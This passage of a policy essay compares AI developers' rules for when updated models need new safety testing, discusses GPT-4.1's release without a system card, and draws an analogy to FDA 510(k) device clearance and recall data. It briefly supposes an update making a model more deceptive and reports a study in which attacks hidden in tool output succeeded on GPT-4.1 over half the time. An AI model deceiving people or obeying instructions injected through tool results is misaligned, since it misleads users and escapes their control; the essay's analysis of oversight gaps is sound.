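| Google DeepMind | The first release of a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | The later version had no such gain |

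Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's limits were more precise than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which left more to judgement. That makes their rules harder for an outsider to check but easier to apply to unanticipated changes.

Anthropic's rule also prevented small increases from adding up without a new assessment, because it measured the change since the last full assessment. Suppose each new model uses three times the effective compute of the one before. If a company compared each model only with its predecessor, no model would reach a fourfold limit, even though effective compute would grow 27-fold in three steps. Measured from the last full assessment, the increase is ninefold by the second step, which triggers a new assessment.

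All three rules relied mainly on capability. The transport assumption is that a model's risk stays about the same until its capabilities change noticeably. This is plausible for help with weapons, the kind of risk these frameworks were largely written to control, but less plausible for behaviour. An update could make a model more deceptive without making it more capable, and a trigger based on capability alone would miss the change. The Code's triggers are better in this respect because they include changes in a model's tendencies.

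The rules reduce regret from wrongly withholding a model by letting developers release minor updates without delay. This argument is stronger when models are replaced faster. If a model will be useful for eight weeks instead of 26, a four-week test takes up half that time and loses up to 2 per task in the running example. Minimax regret would then favour immediate release as long as the highest credible rate was below 12 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for the 26-week model. This result is uncomfortable because a company could justify less testing by releasing models more often. A regulator could avoid rewarding this by assuming the same useful life for all developers' models.

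### GPT-4.1 and missing reports

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, or system card. It explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

This explanation relies on the same transport assumption as the capability triggers. If OpenAI had already assessed more capable models and found their risks acceptable, GPT-4.1 should not have created a much larger risk of, say, a biological attack. But customers also need to know how a model behaves in ordinary use. In a later study by Sakib and colleagues, attacks hidden in a tool's output worked on GPT-4.1 more than half the time. Knowing that GPT-4.1 was less capable than frontier models would not have revealed this weakness.

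A developer that publishes no report may still have run tests, but outsiders have to choose a range without the results. For a customer whose break-even rate is 8 per cent, a single published rate with a known number of runs could be more useful than any argument about how GPT-4.1 compares with other models.

Releases of this kind can now comply with the Code, because providers don't need to publish a summary for a similarly safe model. The AI Office gets a report, which limits the regret from a wrongful release if its staff have time to check it. The exemption does little to prevent wrongful withholding, because once a company has written the report, publishing a summary would hardly delay the release.

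### Medical devices cleared by comparison

Medical devices have a longer record of such rules. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can market a new device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines this as being "as safe and effective" as the predicate, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*.

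The transport assumption is that the new device is about as safe as its predicate. The rule also assumes that the predicate is safe enough, but manufacturers may use a predicate even if it has had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied all 156 devices cleared by this route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44.1 per cent) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for later ones, and about half of those 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

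The 44.1 per cent figure applies only to devices that were themselves recalled. Becker's Hospital Review wrongly reported that more than two in five of all devices authorised by this route had recalled predicates. In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) studied a much broader sample of 35,176 devices and found that 93.9 per cent of applicants cited no predicate with an ongoing recall.

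In a more useful comparison, which used matched predicates, Kadakia and colleagues found that devices cleared on the basis of a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). This doesn't prove that the predicate's fault caused the later recall. Matching may not have removed all differences in risk between kinds of device, and regulators may watch devices related to a recalled one more closely.

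Even so, the result supports part of the transport assumption, since devices resemble their predicates enough for a predicate's record to help predict theirs. It is a mistake to use that resemblance to justify clearance but ignore it when the predicate turns out to be dangerous.

The FDA can't decide whether to clear a device from the risk ratio alone, because the absolute risk matters too. Suppose clearance is right whenever the chance of a serious recall is below 8 per cent. If similar devices with sound predicates have a 0.5 per cent chance, a recalled predicate would raise it to 3.2 per cent, and clearance would still be right. If they have a 2 per cent chance, a recalled predicate would raise it to 12.8 per cent, and the FDA should ask for more evidence.

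Everhart and colleagues found that 11.4 per cent of their 35,176 devices had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. Class II recalls are less serious than Class I, so the rate of dangerous faults must be lower than that. A recall also does not always mean that clearance was a mistake, since the manufacturer may have fixed the fault while the device continued to help patients.

Their study also found more recalls among devices that cited several predicates. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) explains that a unique combination of devices can affect safety in unexpected ways. An AI developer could run into the same problem by combining one model's training method with another's tools. Tests of the two earlier models would not reveal a fault that appears only when the method and tools are used together.

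Recall data show only one side of the regret because they leave out the patients who would have gone without a useful device if the FDA had required a full trial each time. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who co-wrote the study, defends the route on these grounds, saying it "energizes innovation and competition", but wants more guidance for riskier applications.

Barring predicates with ongoing recalls would be a good first step. Only about 6 per cent of applicants in the broader sample cited one, so the rule would delay few devices, and those manufacturers could still look for another predicate or supply direct evidence. The rule would miss some of the cases that Kadakia and colleagues counted, because some of the recalls had probably ended. The FDA could ask manufacturers in those cases to show that the new device doesn't share the fault.
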